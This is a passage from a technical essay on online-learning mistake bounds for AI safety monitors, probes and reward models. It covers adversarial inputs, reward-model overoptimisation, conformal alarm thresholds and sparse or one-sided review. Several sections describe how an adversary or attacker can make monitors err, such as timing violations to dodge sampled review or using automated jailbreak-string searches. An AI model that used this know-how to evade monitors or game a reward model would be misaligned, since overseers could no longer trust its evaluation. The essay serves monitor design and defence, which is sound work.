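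$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = w\cdot\big(\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)\big).$$

If $z$ is the difference between the two feature lists, the model prefers the first output exactly when $w\cdot z > 0$, so comparing two outputs is a linear classification of the single vector $z$. The perceptron works unchanged. When it picks the wrong output, it adds the features of the output that the judge preferred to $w$ and subtracts those of the other. Swapping the order of the two outputs reverses the sign of both $z$ and the label, so the update is the same.

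If each output's feature vector has length at most $R$, the difference between two of them has length at most $2R$, so the bound becomes $(2R/\gamma)^2$. Here a margin of $\gamma$ means that some weight vector of length 1 scores the preferred output at least $\gamma$ higher than the other in every comparison. With $R = 1$ and a margin of 0.05, the reward model makes at most 1,600 mistakes.

This assumption is demanding because people often compare two outputs that are about equally good. At a margin of 0.01, the bound is 40,000 mistakes. Judges who choose almost at random between such outputs may even contradict one another, and then no weight vector fits all the labels.

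Developers commonly build a reward model from a language model by putting a linear layer on top. The perceptron bound applies if they freeze the language model and update only that layer. If they update the whole network, the features change between rounds, and the proof no longer applies.

### Neural networks

*Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025) proves that several kinds of one-layer neural network can be learned with a bounded number of mistakes. It also proves that no learner can guarantee a finite number of mistakes for networks with two or more layers, even with only a few neurons.

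Counting every inexact answer as a mistake may be too strict for reward models that predict a numerical rating. *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. With two such neurons and a single input, an adversary can force a learner to give inexact answers forever, yet some learner keeps its total squared error finite. For $k$ neurons and $d$ inputs, with bounded weights and inputs, this total is at most of order $k^2\log^4 d$. If the total stays below $C$, at most $100C$ predictions can be off by more than 0.1.

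That guarantee doesn't apply to comparisons. If one output deserves a score of 0.70 and another 0.68, errors of 0.02 in opposite directions can reverse their order. A reward model can have a small total error and still pick the wrong output many times, unless the outputs it compares always deserve scores that differ by some minimum amount.

*Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) again requires a margin, here for networks that output a label. The neurons output only $+1$ or $-1$. The first layer divides the space of possible items into regions, and the later layers give each region a label. If every item lies at least $\gamma$ from every first-layer boundary, then only a limited number of regions can contain items, but that limit grows exponentially with the number of inputs when $\gamma$ is small. Since the later layers can label the regions in any combination,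 a correction in one region gives the learner no information about the others. An adversary can therefore force one mistake per region, as it can with severity scores when any labelling is allowed.

Either of two further assumptions removes the dependence on the number of inputs. If the label depends on only $k$ directions in the input space, the bound is roughly $(1.5/\gamma)^{k+2}$. With three directions and a margin of 0.05, that is about 24 million mistakes. If instead every neuron in every layer has a margin of at least $\gamma$, the bound for two labels and a network of depth $L$ is about $1/\gamma^{4L+2}$. The following table compares these bounds with the linear ones, taking $R = 1$ and omitting constant and logarithmic factors for the networks.

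| Margin | Linear probe | Linear reward model | Network, $L=1$ | Network, $L=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 100 | 16 thousand | 9.8 million |
| 0.1 | 100 | 400 | 1 million | 10 billion |
| 0.05 | 400 | 1,600 | 64 million | 10 trillion |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1 trillion | $10^{20}$ |

The true figures for networks may be much smaller. When every neuron has a margin, Daniely and colleagues give a lower bound only on the order of the smaller of $1/\gamma^2$ and the number of inputs, and they leave open whether the number of mistakes must grow exponentially with depth. Their learner also differs greatly from ordinary training, since it takes a weighted vote among many candidate predictors instead of adjusting one network by gradient descent.

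Some monitors and reward models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) models such a system as an unknown next-token rule that runs for $M$ steps, with the last token as the verdict. Let $d$ be the Littlestone dimension of the class of next-token rules. If each correction gives only the right verdict, the best mistake bound is at most of order $d\log(dM)$. If it also gives the correct reasoning in full, the bound is $d$, however long the reasoning is.

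Showing the learner the full correct reasoning helps because it identifies the learner's first wrong token. Before that token, the learner's reasoning matches the correct reasoning, so the error is an ordinary next-token mistake, and a good learner of next-token rules makes at most $d$ of those. This is a reason for safety teams to have reviewers correct the steps of a monitor's reasoning as well as its conclusion. However, the result assumes that one fixed next-token rule produces all the correct reasoning, and two careful reviewers may reach the same verdict through different reasoning.

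The same paper shows that the best mistake bound for linear next-token rules that read the last $d$ bits of text is of order $d^2$ with either kind of feedback. Halving achieves this bound because there are at most about $2^{d^2}$ such rules, and running them for more steps doesn't create new ones. With a window of 1,000 bits, the bound is on the order of a million mistakes.

### Why large language models have no useful figure

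None of these theorems gives a useful number for a monitor or reward model in which a whole large language model keeps learning. The margin results don't cover attention, which such models use to combine information from different parts of a text. Even if they did, nobody could verify a margin at every neuron for items that haven't arrived yet. For a network of depth 32 with a margin of 0.05, the formula in the table would give a bound of about $10^{169}$ mistakes.

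Counting the possible rules gives a better bound. The safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B has about 8 billion parameters. If each is stored in 16 bits, the parameters have at most $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so the logarithmic bound is 128 billion mistakes. A monitor that checked a million items a day could misjudge every one for 350 years without exceeding that bound.

The true dimension of such a class may be far lower, but it can't be small if the network is flexible. A network that can fit any labels on some set of 100,000 items has a VC dimension of at least 100,000, and the Littlestone dimension is never less than the VC dimension. Developers usually want this flexibility, but it raises the worst-case mistake bound.

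Developers can still get a usable bound by limiting what keeps learning after release. If they freeze the network and update only a probe with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each, counting the possible rules gives a bound of 65,536 mistakes. If the probe also has a margin of 0.05, the perceptron bound is 400. However, the correct rule must now be a linear function of the features the frozen network computes, which is a much stronger assumption than that some setting of all the network's parameters is correct.

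### Computing the dimension

For cut-offs and intervals, a formula gives the dimension immediately. For any other finite class, a program could in principle compute it from a table with one row per item, one column per rule, and "flag" or "pass" in each cell. The program would apply the recursive formula from the previous section, trying every item at the root of the mistake tree, then every item at the next level, and so on. For the severity score, whose table has about a million cells, a program that used no shortcuts would have to try about $10^{30}$ sequences of ten items.

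Computer scientists have strong evidence that no algorithm computes the dimension quickly for every table. *Simple Online Learning with Consistent Oracle* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2024) cites a 1998 result by Frances and Litman that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm computes the dimension of a table of size $n$ in time $n^{o(\log n)}$. If those assumptions hold, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, so exact calculation becomes impractical for large tables.

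Manurangsi and Rubinstein showed in 2017 that approximating the dimension is also hard, assuming that no randomised algorithm solves certain logic puzzles much faster than exhaustive search. Manurangsi extended this work in 2023. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) cites these papers for the conclusion that approximation within any constant factor is intractable. A developer therefore can't expect an efficient program whose answer is always within, say, a factor of ten of the true dimension.

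This is a problem for the Standard Optimal Algorithm, which compares two Littlestone dimensions in every round. Kozachinskiy and Steifer report that Hasrati and Ben-David found infinite classes of finite Littlestone dimension, each given as a list of programs, for which no computer program can carry out the algorithm.

A learner with limited computing time may also have to make more mistakes, whatever algorithm it uses. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) constructs classes that a learner can learn with a single mistake if it can spend exponential time on each item, and studies how many more mistakes a faster learner has to make.

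### Learners that can only ask for a rule that fits

Developers can usually retrain a model until it fits every label collected so far, which is simpler than computing a dimension. Theorists describe this with a consistent oracle, a procedure that returns some rule in the class that agrees with all the labels. For a class written as a table, the procedure only has to go through the columns until one fits. In this setting, the learner knows only what the oracle returns and, perhaps, the class's Littlestone dimension $d$.

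Kozachinskiy and Steifer give a short argument that an adversary can force such a learner to make a number of mistakes exponential in $d$. The adversary presents $2^{d+1}-1$ different items. It labels each one opposite to the learner's prediction, so the learner is wrong every time, and then returns any rule that fits the labels so far. The learner sees at most $2^{d+1}-1$ rules in total, so by the logarithmic bound they form a class of dimension at most $d$, as the setting requires.

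For $d = 10$ that is 2,047 mistakes, compared with 10 for a learner that knows the class. The adversary can force so many more mistakes because it can make up the class as it goes, choosing rules whose verdicts on future items give the learner no information. The same paper uses a longer argument to raise the minimum to $3^d$, which is 59,049 for $d = 10$.

Kozachinskiy and Steifer also give an algorithm that makes at most on the order of $256^d$ mistakes. It asks the oracle for a new rule only after a mistake, keeps some of the earlier rules, and predicts by majority vote among them. Each prediction takes little time, but the bound is about $10^{24}$ mistakes for $d = 10$. The best possible base is between 3 and 256. They suggest the number of mistakes may be far lower in practice, but report no experiments that test this.

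The number of mistakes is still exponential in $d$ with a more powerful oracle. Attias and colleagues let the learner submit any set of items with any labels, including labels that no reviewer gave, and receive the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on them. The learner may also randomize its predictions, but it still makes on the order of $2^d$ mistakes on average. In their construction, the adversary draws future items from regions so small that the learner has no chance of hitting them with a finite number of queries, so the rules it receives carry no information about those items. With $d = 10$, the learner has to guess the labels of 1,024 items.

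These results suggest why retraining on every correction may not be enough. The retrained model labels every past item correctly, but many rules would do the same, and its labels for new items depend on which of those rules training happens to return. Gradient descent may favour rules that generalise well, rather than choosing the worst one as an adversary would, but developers would have to establish this about their training process, because a perfect fit to past labels doesn't imply it.

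### Does this hardness make alignment unpredictable?

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, draw a much broader conclusion from the hardness of computing the Littlestone dimension. They argue that nobody can efficiently predict how many mistakes a language model will make when responding to a harmful request, and that this may protect the model from attackers.

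One paper treats writing a response as online learning. Each safe response is a rule that says which tokens belong in it. As the model writes, it predicts whether each token belongs, and every departure from the correct safe response counts as a mistake. The best possible mistake bound is the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses. Since no efficient algorithm can compute or approximate this number in general, the paper concludes that the model's alignment is unpredictable.

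They call the result "safety symmetry" because it applies equally to developers and attackers. The attacker in their theorem can only send prompts and ask whether a given token is part of a given safe response. Such an attacker can't work out the dimension, and they argue that this prevents the attacker from breaking the model's alignment in a predictable way. Responsible users face the same uncertainty but have a model that its developers have tested and repaired. The symmetry no longer holds if attackers already know the safe responses, for example because they planted some in the training data. Spelda and Stritecky therefore recommend keeping safe responses private. Developers could collect people's preferences in public, then use them to generate a separate, secret set of responses for training.

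To illustrate the argument, they asked language models what the hardness of computing the Littlestone dimension teaches us. They stipulated that this was a restricted request and that the safe answer was a sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper: "There is no efficient learner that can commit to a concrete mistake bound." Given only the paper's title, GPT-4o produced a different sentence, which they judged safe. When they attached the paper, GPT-4o, two Gemini models and OpenAI's o3-mini all began their answers with the expected sentence, as they had predicted for GPT-4o. Finally, they added a false hint that such a learner exists, and GPT-4o gave an answer they judged unsafe. They show one completion for each request.

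These examples show that a model is more likely to quote a sentence if the sentence is in its prompt. They don't measure a mistake bound. Spelda and Stritecky set the bound for GPT-4o at 13 because the safe sentence is 13 tokens long in its tokenizer, but the Littlestone dimension is a property of a class of rules, not of a single response. A class that contains only this sentence has dimension 0, and a dimension of 13 would require at least 8,192 different responses. Spelda and Stritecky also predicted at least 13 mistakes in the cases where the model reproduced the sentence correctly.

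The hardness results show that no efficient algorithm works for every table. The proofs use special tables that encode difficult logic puzzles. Spelda and Stritecky use the same construction to produce a class of safe responses, but give no evidence that a real model's responses have this structure. Many natural classes don't, including cut-offs and safe ranges, whose dimension can be computed with a formula.

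Even when a table's dimension is hard to compute, a useful upper bound may be easy to find. The columns can be counted, and the base-2 logarithm of their number is a valid mistake bound. If there are a million safe responses to a request, the dimension is at most 19. The true value could be 1, so this doesn't approximate the dimension within a constant factor, but a developer who wants assurance needs only an upper bound. Winnow and the perceptron also have proven mistake bounds, and neither algorithm computes a dimension.

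The difficulty of computing the dimension also doesn't stop the attacker in the theorem from learning the responses, because the attacker doesn't need the dimension. Someone who can check whether a given token is part of a given safe response can go through the whole table and list the tokens of each response, in time proportional to the table's size.

Knowing a mistake bound is different from being able to predict an output. A developer who knows that a monitor for the severity score will make at most ten mistakes still can't say which items it will get wrong. But anyone with access to a model can run it to see how it responds to a prompt, and run it many times to estimate how often it fails. Attackers already do this. Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite an automated search by Zou and colleagues for strings of text that make models comply with harmful requests, and some of these strings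 work on several models. The search doesn't require the Littlestone dimension or a list of safe responses, so keeping the responses secret wouldn't stop it.

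## What changes if the inputs are not the worst possible?

An adversary forces ten mistakes on the severity score by choosing each item. Ordinary traffic would rarely arrive in that order. If items come at random, or if something limits the adversary's choice, some classes have much better guarantees, and the VC dimension often matters more than the Littlestone dimension.

### Items that arrive at random

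Suppose an item is unsafe when its score, which can be any number between 0 and 1, reaches an unknown cut-off. An adversary can force a learner to make a mistake on every item, even over 10,000 items. If those items are instead independent draws from one distribution, a simple learner makes fewer than ten mistakes on average. It flags every score at or above the lowest one that a reviewer has labelled unsafe, and passes the rest.

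This learner never raises a false alarm. Its expected number of missed violations follows in three steps:

1. In round $t$, the learner errs only if the newest item is unsafe and scores lower than every earlier unsafe item.
2. Because the items are independent draws from one distribution, every order of the $t$ items is equally likely. The lowest-scoring unsafe item is therefore the newest with probability at most $1/t$.
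3. Adding up the rounds gives at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1T \approx \ln T + 0.58$ expected mistakes.

That is 9.8 mistakes for 10,000 items and 14.4 for a million. On the severity score with 1,023 levels, an adversary can make the same learner miss 1,023 violations by presenting every score in descending order, all of them unsafe. If every level is equally likely, the learner misses at most 7.5 violations on average, however long the run.

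For a class of VC dimension $v$, a suitable learner has at most a $v/t$ chance of making a mistake in round $t$. Suppose the learner sees the labels of all but one of $t$ items. If the class allows two labellings that differ only on the hidden item, the learner has to guess, and its guess is wrong for one of them. The number of such pairs is at most $v$ times the number of labellings, and the learner can spread its wrong guesses so that no labelling gets more than $v$ of them. The newest item is equally likely to be any of the $t$, which gives the $v/t$ bound, and the resulting bound on total mistakes over $T$ rounds grows like $v\ln T$. Goel and colleagues describe the gap between this result and Littlestone's as the main motivation for studying settings between the two.

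The bound can still be large when the inputs are random. For a linear probe with 4,096 weights, which has VC dimension 4,096, it is about 26,600 mistakes over a million items. That is less than half the bound of 65,536 from counting the possible settings of 16-bit weights, and it doesn't require a margin. However, it only limits the average number of mistakes, and it grows as more items arrive.

### An adversary with imperfect aim

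Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, study an adversary that chooses a probability distribution in each round instead of an exact item. It can base its choice on everything that has happened so far, but it can't concentrate its probability too much. For every set of items $A$, its distribution $\mu$ must satisfy

$$\mu(A) \le \frac{U(A)}{\sigma},$$

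where $U(A)$ is the probability of $A$ under the uniform distribution. With $\sigma = 1$ the items are uniformly random, and as $\sigma$ approaches 0 the adversary becomes unrestricted. With $\sigma = 0.01$, it can put all its probability on one hundredth of the range, but no more than a tenth of it on one thousandth of the range.

This restriction makes a continuous cut-off learnable. The learner can place its own cut-off halfway between the highest score labelled safe and the lowest labelled unsafe. Each mistake then at least halves the gap between those two scores, so after 20 mistakes the gap is narrower than a millionth of the range. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the next item falls inside the gap with probability at most 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected number of further mistakes is therefore at most one, for a total of 21. In general, the expected total is at most about $\log_2(T/\sigma)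 + 2$. If the adversary can concentrate items on one millionth of the range, this bound is about 35 mistakes over the same 10,000 rounds.

*Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries* (2011) proposed smoothed online learning with cut-offs as its motivating example. For years the known guarantees in terms of the VC dimension covered only adversaries that fix all their distributions in advance. Haghtalab and colleagues extended them to adversaries that adapt. Their learner's expected regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

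$$\sqrt{T v \ln\frac{T}{v\sigma}} + v\ln\frac{T}{v\sigma},$$

whether or not any rule fits all the labels. They also show that for some classes no learner can do much better. The proof draws a pool of roughly $1/\sigma$ uniformly random items for each item the adversary presents, in such a way that the adversary's item is very likely to be in the pool. The adversary's whole sequence is then part of a larger random collection, and random items rarely crowd into a small region where the learner is still uncertain.

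### Items known in advance

Suppose a company has a log of 10,000 agent actions, and a monitor can read the whole log in advance. The monitor then predicts the label for one action at a time, and a reviewer labels each action after the prediction. Theorists call this setting transductive.

Knowing the items in advance helps a great deal when the rule is a cut-off on a continuous score. A cut-off can divide 10,000 different scores in only 10,001 ways, so the halving algorithm makes at most 13 mistakes. More generally, a class of VC dimension $v$ can label $n$ items in at most about $n^v$ ways, so halving makes at most on the order of $v\log n$ mistakes. Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023), in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, prove that the best possible number of mistakes behaves in one of three ways as $n$ grows: it grows in proportion to $n$ if the VC dimension is infinite,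 grows like $\log n$ if the VC dimension is finite but the Littlestone dimension is infinite, and stops growing if the Littlestone dimension is finite.

For the severity score, knowing the items in advance does not reduce the number of mistakes an adversary can force. The adversary can publish every score in the mistake tree, level by level from the root. Earlier labels settle most of these items before they come up, but one item on each level is still open. The adversary contradicts the learner's prediction on each open item, forcing ten mistakes in total.

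*Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) settled the 30-year-old question of how much a learner can gain from seeing the items first. For every class of Littlestone dimension $d$, an adversary can still force at least on the order of $\sqrt d$ mistakes, and for every $d$ there is some class for which a learner can keep its mistakes to that order. The largest possible saving is therefore from $d$ to order $\sqrt d$. Only some classes allow it, and others, such as the severity score, allow no saving.

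In the lower-bound proof, the adversary forces a mistake only when each label would keep at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the surviving rules, and otherwise gives the majority label. Suppose only one surviving rule flags an item. If the learner flags it too, the adversary can call it safe and eliminate only that rule. If the learner calls it safe, contradicting the learner would leave a single rule, and the adversary could force no more mistakes. The adversary starts with $2^d$ rules and uses a list of about $2^{\sqrt d}$ items that is certain to single out one rule by the end. With $\varepsilon$ around $2^{-\sqrt d}$, the majority labels together remove only a modest share of the rules, and each forced mistake divides their number by at most about $2^{\sqrt d}$. Getting from $2^d$ rules down to one therefore takes about $\sqrt d$ mistakes.

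The following table compares the settings for 10,000 items and a continuous cut-off, assuming one rule fits every label.

| How the items arrive | Mistakes on 10,000 items | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary chooses each item freely | 10,000 | Worst case |
| An adversary chooses distributions, with $\sigma = 0.01$ | at most 21 | Average |
| An adversary publishes all the items in advance | at most 13 | Worst case |
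| Independent draws from one distribution | at most 9.8 | Average |

### Outputs optimised against a reward model

The outputs a reward model scores during training are not a random sample. Suppose a reward model ranks outputs correctly, except that one output in a thousand is bad and gets the top score. It would be wrong on at most 0.2% of random pairs. But a system that generates 1,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score will keep a bad output 63% of the time.

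Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score from a reward model keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a way to study this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy. A language model then trains against the proxy, and the researchers check the language model's outputs with the gold model. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), true quality usually improves at first, then often begins to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem without removing it.

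Their proxy stayed fixed during training, whereas an online learner receives corrections. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what happens when developers repeatedly collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. In each of four rounds, a gold model with 7 billion parameters judged pairs of the latest outputs for 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new proxy with 70 or 160 million parameters and optimised a 410-million-parameter language model against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly all the experiments with eight random seeds.

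The Kullback–Leibler divergence measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model is than the original to produce each output. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such divergences, provided each round restarted the language model from its original version. Training each proxy on all the comparisons so far worked best. Most methods gained little after three rounds, and every method still showed some overoptimisation after four.

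Retraining the proxy also didn't lead to recovery when the language model continued from its previous version instead of restarting. The language model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Even with restarts, the proxy's scores diverged from the gold model's in every round once the language model's outputs were very different from those in the latest comparisons. A single fixed model gave all the labels, so disagreement between judges can't explain these failures. But the proxies were much smaller than the gold model and may not have been able to represent its preferences, and they weren't updated for 6,000 steps at a time. Wolf and colleagues measured the quality of outputs, not the number of wrong comparisons, so their results don't directly test a mistake bound.

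Smoothed analysis is probably the closest of these models to what happens in training. Keeping the best of 1,000 outputs makes no output more than 1,000 times likelier than before, so it is a smoothed adversary with $\sigma = 1/1{,}000$ if the language model's usual outputs replace the uniform distribution. For a single continuous cut-off, the argument above then gives at most 25 expected mistakes in 10,000 rounds, as long as the learner measures the gap by the share of usual outputs that fall in it. Reinforcement learning can increase an output's probability by a much larger factor. A divergence of 200 means that some outputs have become at least $e^{200}$ times likelier, which raises the upper bound from the same argument to at least 303 expected mistakes.

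Those figures are encouraging for a single cut-off, but a neural reward model is much more flexible. Wolf and colleagues collected 1,000 comparisons in each of the four rounds. If a proxy can fit any labels on 4,000 comparisons, its VC dimension is at least 4,000, and a VC-based bound allows it to get all of them wrong.

The comparison with an adversary is also inexact because the language model is trained to get high scores, not to find mistakes. Training moves it towards outputs that the reward model overrates, but not towards outputs that the reward model underrates. Developers may therefore never see the underrating errors, even if they are common.

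### Guarantees that need the future to resemble the past

Some users deliberately search for inputs that a monitor will miss. Many statistical guarantees for monitors still assume that future inputs will resemble those the developers have already collected.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a separate model, the verifier, to estimate after each step how likely a response or conversation is to be safe. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold. To keep false alarms below a rate $\epsilon$, they take $n$ examples known to be safe and choose the highest threshold that satisfies

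$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon,$$

where $\hat R$ is the share of these examples that would set off an alarm. With 99 safe examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold may produce four false alarms among them. The guarantee then says that the false-alarm rate on new items will be at most 5%, averaged over the possible sets of examples. A stricter version gives the limit with a chosen level of confidence.

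Unlike a mistake bound, this method doesn't need a consistent target or labels after release. But it limits the rate of false alarms rather than the total, so a 5% limit allows 50,000 false alarms in a million safe conversations. It also requires the examples to be exchangeable with future data, which roughly means that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference.

In tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations, the method kept false alarms within the chosen limits. The share of unsafe items it caught depended on the verifier. With a verifier trained for the task, the monitor caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one dataset, but with Llama Guard it caught fewer than 80% in a set of conversations where people had tried to provoke harm.

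An attacker who invents a new kind of violation doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee, which depends only on safe items. Schirmer and colleagues can also choose the threshold to limit missed violations, but a new attack breaks the assumption behind that version. They tested it only on mathematical problems, where nobody was trying to evade the monitor, and they list the verifier's robustness to attack among the method's limitations.

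Safe items can change too. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds for monitors that read an agent's activations on AgentDojo, aiming for at most 10% false alarms. On the test cases, the two main monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. A third monitor ranked attempts well overall, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao labels this evidence insufficient because the study had required 40 such cases in advance.

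The same paper calculates how many safe cases a developer needs to set the threshold. If the threshold is the most suspicious score among $m$ independent safe cases, the chance that more than 5% of future safe cases exceed it is at most $0.95^m$. Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 cases. In a second experiment Gao had only 23, too few even for a 10% limit, so the monitor issued no alarms. Even with enough cases, the bound doesn't apply if the deployed agent behaves differently from the one that produced them.

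Developers can try to detect such changes. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared recent scores from four classifiers with their earlier scores. This test detected 86.8% of the changes, after about 40 items on average, without a false alarm on a matching stream that hadn't changed. Most of the changes were from harmless prompts to harmful ones, so this result doesn't show that the test would detect a subtler attack. Leong also tried to correct for the changes by giving more weight to past examples that resembled the new ones. For three of the four classifiers, the weight calculation failed without any visible sign. Compressing the data beforehand improved the results on the one type of change that Leong retested.

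Estimates based on the VC dimension also assume that new inputs resemble earlier ones. *Theoretical predictions on the sample efficiency of training policies and activation monitors* uses the VC dimension as a first guess at how many labelled examples a monitor needs to recognise an AI system's deliberate bad actions. In the post's test on a simple linear rule, the error didn't shrink at the predicted rate. Real examples of bad behaviour may also be scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found on spam and honesty tasks that adding many harmless examples helped, on average, when they had very few examples of what they wanted to detect.

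The post on sample efficiency also warns that training may make a model's intention to sabotage less clear in its activations. A probe would then be applied to items unlike those it learned from, for much the same reason as a reward model is. The post's preferred estimate is based on online gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters a little after each item. If the penalty for errors is a convex function of the parameters, this method has a regret bound that holds even when the items change. However, a monitor with low regret can still make many errors, and the method requires it to find out the penalty in every round.

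## What if the learner is told about only some of its mistakes?

A company whose monitor checks a million actions a day can't have people label all of them. Suppose reviewers instead label a share $p$ of the items, chosen at random, and the learner updates only on those. Take a learner that makes at most $M$ mistakes with full feedback. One rule still fits all the reviewed items, so the learner makes at most $M$ mistakes among them. Reviewers catch each mistake with probability $p$, so the expected total number of mistakes $E$ satisfies

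$$pE \le M, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad E \le \frac{M}{p}.$$

If reviewers label 1% of items, the ten mistakes on the severity score become about 1,000, because the learner makes 99 bad decisions that nobody notices, on average, before a reviewer corrects one. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, a post from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, gives the same figures.

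An adversary can force this many mistakes by repeating each item in the mistake tree until a reviewer labels it. The figure is an average, with a standard deviation of about 315, and one error in twenty goes unlabeled through about 300 repetitions. The calculation assumes that attackers can't predict which items reviewers will pick. If reviewers sample only weekday traffic, an attacker can send the same violation every weekend and the monitor will never learn from the mistake.

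As $p$ approaches zero, the bound becomes infinite, which is why a frozen model has no mistake bound.

### When review seldom reaches the error

Reviewers may also be able to check only a small piece of each decision. In the Arbital post, Christiano imagines asking an AI whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer without counting the primes, the training process has the AI answer the same question for the ranges 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the original answer if the three answers are consistent. It then picks one of the two ranges and checks that answer in the same way. After about 13 halvings, it reaches a claim about a single number, such as "4,637 is prime", which a person checks by hand.

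Suppose the AI's only false belief is that 1 is prime. There are 1,007 primes up to 8,000, but the AI counts 1,008 and answers "even". It counts 551 primes up to 4,000 instead of 550, and correctly counts 457 from 4,001 to 8,000, so it answers "odd" for both. Two odd numbers have an even sum, so the answers are consistent and the AI gets its reward. Every further check succeeds unless the process ends at the number 1, which happens with probability 1/8,000. So the AI gives about 8,000 wrong answers before anyone corrects it, even though a person checks one of its claims every time.

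The formula $M/p$ gives the same result, because the AI has one mistake to make and only one of the 8,000 possible final checks exposes it. A monitor that judges whole agent sessions can fail in the same way. If it passes a session of 8,000 actions and is wrong about one of them, a reviewer who examines a single random action will almost certainly agree with the verdict. Christiano concludes that a training process needs a way to direct attention to the items most likely to surprise the learner.

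### Labels only for flagged items

A monitor's own predictions often determine which labels it gets. A person examines each action it flags and finds out whether the alarm was justified, but nobody checks the actions it lets through. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long called this kind of feedback apple tasting, because a person who throws an apple away without tasting it never finds out whether it was rotten. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Apple Tasting* that spam filters have the opposite problem. Users see the messages that the filter lets through, but often don't check those it marks as spam.

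One-sided feedback, where the learner gets labels only for items it flags, can stop a good learner from learning anything. In the earlier example where an intruder controls exactly one account, a learner that passes everything until its first mistake makes only one mistake with full feedback. With one-sided feedback, it never finds out about that mistake, so it keeps passing everything and misses every violation.

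The learner therefore has to flag some items that are probably safe. Suppose it flags each item from an unlabelled account with probability $q$, and stops flagging an account once a reviewer has found it safe. As soon as it flags the intruder, it knows the rule and makes no more mistakes. Over $T$ rounds, it raises at most $qT$ false alarms on average, and it misses at most $(1-q)/q$ violations on average before it catches the intruder. For 10,000 rounds, the limits are:

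| Chance of flagging an unlabelled item | Expected false alarms | Expected missed violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1,000 | 9 | 1,009 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 99 | 199 |
| 1/1,000 | 10 | 999 | 1,009 |

The total is lowest when $q$ is about $1/\sqrt T$, which gives about $2\sqrt T$ mistakes.

Raman and colleagues' lower-bound argument shows that no learner can do much better. An adversary presents 100 blocks of 100 items, with a different account in each block. It knows the algorithm, so it can calculate, for each block, the chance that the learner flags at least one item. If this chance is always at least one half, the adversary makes all the accounts safe, and the learner raises at least 50 false alarms on average. Otherwise, the adversary picks the first account with a chance below one half and makes it the intruder's. The learner then probably misses all 100 violations in that block,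 so it again makes at least 50 mistakes on average.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's method for adapting a full-feedback learner works for any class. Suppose the original learner makes at most $M_+$ false alarms and $M_-$ missed violations. The monitor follows its predictions, except that it flags items the learner would pass with probability $\sqrt{M_-/T}$. The learner updates only on the items that the monitor flags. Among those items, it can be wrong about at most $M_-$ violations that it would have passed. Each of these takes an average of $\sqrt{T/M_-}$ attempts to catch, so the monitor misses at most $\sqrt{TM_-}$ violations on average. The random flags add at most $\sqrt{TM_-}$ false alarms. Altogether, the expected number of mistakes is at most

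$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{TM_-}.$$

Missed violations in the original learner can raise the bound sharply, because the formula multiplies their number by $T$ before taking the square root. A halving learner for the severity score can miss ten violations if it passes on ties. If the limit is ten for each kind of mistake, its bound over 10,000 rounds is 642.

A learner that makes more mistakes with full feedback can have a better bound with one-sided feedback. Suppose the learner passes an item only if at most 32 of the remaining cut-offs would make the item unsafe. Each false alarm removes at least 33 cut-offs, so the learner raises at most 31 before it first misses a violation. After that miss, at most 32 cut-offs remain. The learner then flags anything that could still be unsafe, which adds at most 31 false alarms and no further misses. It can make up to 63 mistakes with full feedback instead of ten,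 but its bound with one-sided feedback is only $62 + 200 = 262$.

### Three rates of growth

Raman and colleagues prove that, with one-sided feedback, the lowest achievable expected number of mistakes grows at one of three rates. The rate depends on how many violations a learner with full feedback must be allowed to miss in order to keep its false alarms below some fixed limit.

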